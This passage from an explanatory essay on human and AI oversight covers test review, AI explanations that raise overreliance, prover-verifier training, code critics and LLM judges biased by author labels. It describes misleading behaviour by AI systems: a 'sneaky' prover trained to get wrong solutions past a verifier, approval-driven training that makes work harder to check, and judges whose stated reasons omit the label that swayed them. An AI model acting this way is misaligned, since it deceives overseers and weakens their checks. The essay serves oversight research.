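If a model writes both the code and the tests, the same mistake can appear in both. For example, if the model wrongly rounds prices down in the code and writes tests that expect this, every test will pass. The reviewer with ten minutes could therefore read the tests instead of the 400 lines of code, because a short list of inputs and expected outputs shows how the model interpreted the task.

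Programmers can also measure how good the tests are by using mutation testing. They make small deliberate mistakes in the program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and count how many cause a test to fail. Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes in the same way.

### Sources, passages and explanations

When no program can check an answer, a tool can still help a person check it faster. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help in an experiment with 162 people. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

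The last column of this table isn't in the paper, but follows approximately from the other figures.

| Help | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

People given explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people given paragraphs. Their overall accuracy held up because they also accepted nearly all of the right answers. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, so a company that measured only speed and accuracy would probably choose the explanations.

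The explanations were especially misleading because participants were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The researchers had actually asked the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong anyway. Participants also had no article to compare the answers with. A model asked to find errors might do much better.

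Paragraphs from the source can leave out something the reader needs, and people who were given them rejected more correct answers than the other groups did. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, accuracy was highest with the full text, though the advantage over paragraphs could be due to chance. The researchers excluded people who hardly opened the supporting information, but in ordinary use many people wouldn't open it, just as most participants in Kim's experiment never opened a source.

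An older experiment found the same pattern with an early version of ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each group had 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims.

| Help | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
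|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were as accurate as people who read passages, and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. ChatGPT alone was right about 78% of the claims, so people who read its explanations would have done slightly better on average by copying its verdict.

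Si and colleagues then showed people two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. This reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate than with the passages alone. Showing them the passages along with ChatGPT's single explanation didn't make them more accurate than the passages alone either.

Arguments on both sides worked better in a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, in which people answered questions about a story they couldn't read while two models argued for different answers. They chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. One likely reason is that a program marked which of the models' quotations appeared in the story. The program couldn't check whether a quotation supported the argument, but it saved people from checking whether the model had made it up.

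### Training answers to be easier to check

The tools so far take the model's answer as it is, but developers could instead train the model to write answers that are easy to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. They had found that ordinary training, which rewarded the model only for correct answers, made its solutions harder to follow and nearly doubled the mistakes that people with limited time made in judging them.

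The researchers then set up a game between a strong model, called the prover, and a weaker one, called the verifier. They repeated these steps over several rounds:

1. They trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. They trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier also accepted.
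4. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training, so it learned to resist the latest tricks.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though no people took part in the game. So a small model can stand in for a hurried reader, at least for problems like these. But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method helps only if developers release the helpful version and it stays helpful.

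Wen's experiment had the opposite result because its rewards imitated approval, while Kirchner's team knew the right answers and rewarded the helpful prover only when it was correct. Kirchner's method is therefore limited to tasks where developers have right answers to train on. The helpful prover also gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone.

In 2026, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee proposed avoiding this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten argument might not show how the solver reached its answer, but this doesn't matter to someone who has to accept or reject the answer, as long as the new argument is valid and they can follow it.

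OpenAI also trained a model to criticise code. Nat McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, although it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer false bugs than the critic alone and caught a similar number of real ones. A specific complaint is much more useful to a hurried reviewer than a general explanation because it shows where to look, but a reviewer who reads only the complaints will miss any bugs the critic missed.

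### Whether a model judges by the name

If an LLM judge does the whole review, its verdict may still depend on the name attached to the output, even though it can read 400 lines in seconds and has no deadline.

An experiment in September 2026 tested this with short pieces of Python code. Three open-weight models acted as reviewers: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each chose whether to merge the code or test it. The instructions said that testing would take three minutes and merging a bug would lose two hours, so testing was worthwhile if the chance of a bug was above 2.5%. There were 63 items, each with a correct version and a version with one planted bug. For each version, only the stated author changed.

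Naming an author typically changed the probability of merging by 0.03 to 0.19. The largest of these shifts was in Qwen, whose average probability of merging rose from about 0.12 with no author named to about 0.31 with Claude Opus 4.6 named. Half of the code had bugs, so the name pushed Qwen towards the worse choice.

Part of that shift had nothing to do with Claude, because a made-up name also raised the probability by 0.08. Qwen's training data was probably too old to include anything about Claude Opus 4.6. If so, Qwen was responding to the family name, much as a person might trust a new model because of its predecessors.

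Each reviewer had a stable order of preference, but no two reviewers had the same one. Qwen rated Anthropic's models highest and its own family lowest. The OpenAI model became more cautious whichever name it saw, but least so for OpenAI's own models and most for Gemma, whose name changed 34 of 126 decisions from merging to testing. The reviewers also didn't consistently favor models from their own country.

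The Claude name raised Qwen's probability of merging by 0.19 when the instructions were in English, 0.08 when they were in Chinese and 0.03 when they were in Polish. Because the increase varied so much with language, it probably doesn't reflect a consistent assessment of Claude's code.

The three reviewers were fairly small models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. A stronger reviewer that ran the code might ignore the name. The experimenter checked only 10 of the 63 items and left the rest to an AI agent.

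### Labels on other kinds of work

Labels had larger effects in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, where ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose the best of three blog posts. Claude picked its own posts 60% of the time when they had their true labels, but 18% of the time when they were labelled "Gemini". Posts generally did better with the Claude label and worse with the Gemini label. Ratings for specific qualities moved by at most 12 percentage points, while choices of the best post moved by up to 50, so a judge may be harder to sway when it answers narrower questions. But the posts covered only ten topics, so a few changed votes could make a large difference.

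Sun and colleagues gave eight language models the same task as the people in their health experiment, who rated answers labelled "human" or "AI". All eight models rated the answers as more trustworthy when the label was "human", as people did. They also gave higher ratings to answers written by an AI, whatever the label.

The researchers then measured attention, or how strongly each word feeds into the calculation, in several open-weight models. Relative to its length, the label received more attention than the answer did, especially when the label was "human". The changes in the ratings show that the label affected them, which the attention measurements alone would not prove. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may learn to rely on the label from training on human preferences. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

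Newer and stronger models still react to labels, though usually less strongly. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing quality of four documents he had written. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Chen", and collected 10,944 scores.

On average, AI names moved the scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10 compared with the other filenames, but a single document's score could differ by as much as 0.85 points between two filenames. Sonnet scored one document 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude rather than a rival, and another 0.56 points lower. Because the direction of the effect varies by document, a company can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every score.

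Popov had to put the filename in the text of the request because the service he used removed the names of uploaded files. In a small extra test with real uploads, the effect was different, so the exact numbers may not hold for other systems.

A program can remove the names every time before the judge sees the work, which makes this remedy easier to apply to models than to people, but the judge can still react to the style. In a second study with 90 AI-written texts, Popov found that GPT and Gemini favoured writing from their own families by 0.34 and 0.55 points, even when the filename didn't identify the source. Claude marked its own family's writing down by 0.28 points.

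### Reasons that leave out the label

An overseer might hope to catch this bias by reading the judge's reasons. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether those reasons mention the label. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between pairs of answers or short stories and briefly explained each choice. Each text had a label that described its source or date.

When GPT-4o compared two answers to everyday questions, it chose the first 72% of the time if the first was labelled as from 2025 and the second as from 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the first 42% of the time. Labels describing the source had a similar but smaller effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time with those labels swapped.

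In their explanations, the models never mentioned a label, only qualities such as clarity and completeness. They had to give their choice before their reason, so the reason may have had little to do with how they chose. Both models are also old now. Still, a sensible-looking explanation is no evidence that a judge ignored the label. A better test is to swap the labels on a sample of work and see whether the verdicts change.

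### Checking the checker

An LLM judge can still be very useful if people spend some of their time testing it. Suppose a team has 100 hours to review 10,000 outputs, of which 500 (5%) are wrong. At five minutes each, people can check 1,200 outputs. If they choose these at random and notice 70% of the errors in them, they will find about 42 of the 500.

Suppose they use a judge instead. They spend 20 hours preparing 240 outputs with known errors, and the judge catches 80% of them, so its true catch rate is probably between 75% and 85%. It then reads all 10,000 outputs and flags about 400 of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, about 1,350 in total. In the remaining 80 hours, people can check 960 of these and find about 199 errors, nearly five times as many as before.

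The result depends heavily on the judge's false alarm rate. If the judge flagged 40% of the right outputs, people would find only about 64 errors. About 100 wrong outputs also pass the judge in the example, and if the judge and the model come from the same family, those could be the ones that both models are most likely to rate as correct.

An overseer with a tested judge also needs only a recent measurement of that judge, not an opinion of every model that produces work. But an overseer who knows the judge's name and not its error rate is relying on reputation again. Even a measured rate, such as the 89% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier blocked, applies only to the kind of error in the test.

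There is some evidence that people pass trust along in this way. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, all three groups had the same answers from the same AI. People who read the AI explanations, which seemed to offer a second opinion, trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did. Their average trust rating was 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

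Reviewers can't rely on a formal checker's name alone, because different versions can give different results on the same proof. A week-old copy of nanoda accepted the false Collatz proof, which the current version would have rejected. When Sutherland checked the Riemann proof, the copy of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't process it, but a newer copy accepted it. He published the exact version of each checker, its output and the proof file so that anyone can rerun the check.
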